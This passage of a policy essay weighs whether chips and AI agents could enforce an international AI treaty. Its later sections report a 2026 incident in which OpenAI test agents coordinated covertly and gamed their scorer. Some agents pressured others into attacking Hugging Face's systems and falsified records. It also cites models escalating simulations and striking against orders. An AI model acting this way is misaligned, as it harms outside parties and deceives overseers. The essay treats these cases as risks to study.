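The condition on storage is the easiest to accept. Suppose three computers each hold a copy of a treaty, and each has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting a particular word in a year. If they compare copies every year and keep the majority version, the word survives unless at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of about three in a million. With five copies, the risk falls to about one in a hundred million. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but a flaw in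 shared software could corrupt every copy at once.

The condition on outside power is much harder to meet. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create the institution and letting it defend itself. Governments have refused to give international bodies even far less power than this. Such an institution might be technically possible, but the argument does not establish that governments would choose to create it.

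Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, had used a similar idea in an earlier series of essays. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called it one of the series' weakest points and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. The later paper made the case in much more detail, but Riedel co-wrote it, so it is not independent support.

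A treaty's permanence can matter even if the treaty lasts less than a million years. Suppose a government would lose 1 unit a year under bad terms. If it discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, the present value of its losses is 7.7 units over ten years and 20 under an endless treaty. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the figures are 9.5 and 100. A patient government therefore has particular reason to fear a rule that it cannot later break or repeal.

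### Whether a way out would restore the veto

Negotiators could reduce states' fear that enforcement would be permanent by letting members leave, setting an expiry date, or giving several governments a share of the digital keys that release the chips. Each option could also help a violator escape enforcement.

| Way out | Protection against bad terms | Does it restore the veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate exit | Strong | In effect, because an accused state could leave before the penalty |
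| Exit after a year's notice | Fairly strong | No, if the chips stay locked until the year ends |
| Fixed expiry date | Strong after that date, but none before | Only over renewal |
| Release by seven of ten governments | Depends on winning their votes | Not for one state, but any four could refuse a release |

An exit after a long notice period seems the best compromise. A veto protects a state immediately, but a year's notice gives other governments time to respond. Chips could also enforce the notice period better than a written promise. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT with one day's notice instead of the usual three months. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, before it suspended its withdrawal. Chips under outside control could have stayed locked whatever the government announced.

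Even then, negotiators would have to decide whose chips to unlock at the end. If only the departing country's chips were unlocked, it would gain a head start. If all members' chips were unlocked together, no country would gain a head start, but a single government could end the agreement for everyone. A country that made enough chips of its own would not have to wait under either option.

An expiry date lets any indispensable member end a treaty by refusing to renew it. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI treaty between the United States and China could end the same way. A ten-year treaty might still be worth having, especially if the alternative were no treaty, but companies could prepare large training runs to start the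 day after it expired.

Dividing the keys changes who decides, but people still have to make the decision. A government that could release its own chips could escape punishment. If it needed the consent of seven out of ten key-holders, it would have to trust them to let it leave when the treaty became unfair. Requiring their consent therefore brings back the fear of a hostile majority that the fixed rule was supposed to reduce.

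### Whether AI agents are reliable enough to enforce rules

A chip that counts operations has a narrow, fixed task, but an AI agent that investigates a site or chooses a penalty has to interpret instructions and decide what to do next. Governments already worry that international officials will exceed their authority, and the Hugging Face incident gives them good reason to worry about AI agents too.

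METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI began testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and more than half of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

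Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead of reporting that they could not finish. An enforcement agent could face a similar problem if a government withheld evidence the agent needed, and the agent might break into a network to get it.

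Some agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. According to OpenAI, one agent paused after concluding that it should not harm another company's real systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. This would be a serious weakness in a system whose inspectors had to resist pressure from the state they were inspecting.

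The agents also misunderstood the rule they were trying to get around. They had found a way to produce the correct answers within hours, but thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check, so much of the agents' later effort, including the attack, did not even help them cheat. If such agents enforced a treaty automatically, they could do great damage simply because they had misread it.

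Their attempts to falsify records matter for verification. METR found successful small-scale falsification in parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that reached its graders and monitors. The two organisations may have been describing different records, but a treaty would need logs that both sides accepted.

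OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages between them. It had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. In later tests, the normal ChatGPT set-up reduced the agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems by as much as a hundredfold or more. This is encouraging, although METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. A hundredfold reduction would still leave some risk in a large enforcement system. If agents attacked surrounding systems in one task out of 20, the reduction would lower the rate to one in 2,000, and a body that ran 100,000 checks a year could still expect about 50 attacks.

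Short, narrow tasks would probably be safer. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when allowed to reason for longer. An AI inspector with one question, no outside connection and a strict time limit would have fewer chances to go wrong than an agent told to make a country comply by any suitable means.

Older experiments also suggest caution about letting AI choose penalties. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts and all escalated them, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Current models are different, and a simulation has no real victims, but better reasoning did not remove the problem in the 2025 study.

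Investigating an AI enforcer could be almost as hard as investigating a state. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. The researchers had so many long transcripts that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". An international inspectorate would need a legal right to such records and some way to check its own AI assistants.

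Governments could let AI agents collect evidence and leave penalties to simpler devices or to people. However, the devices could punish only measurable breaches, and people could again vote to protect a friendly government.
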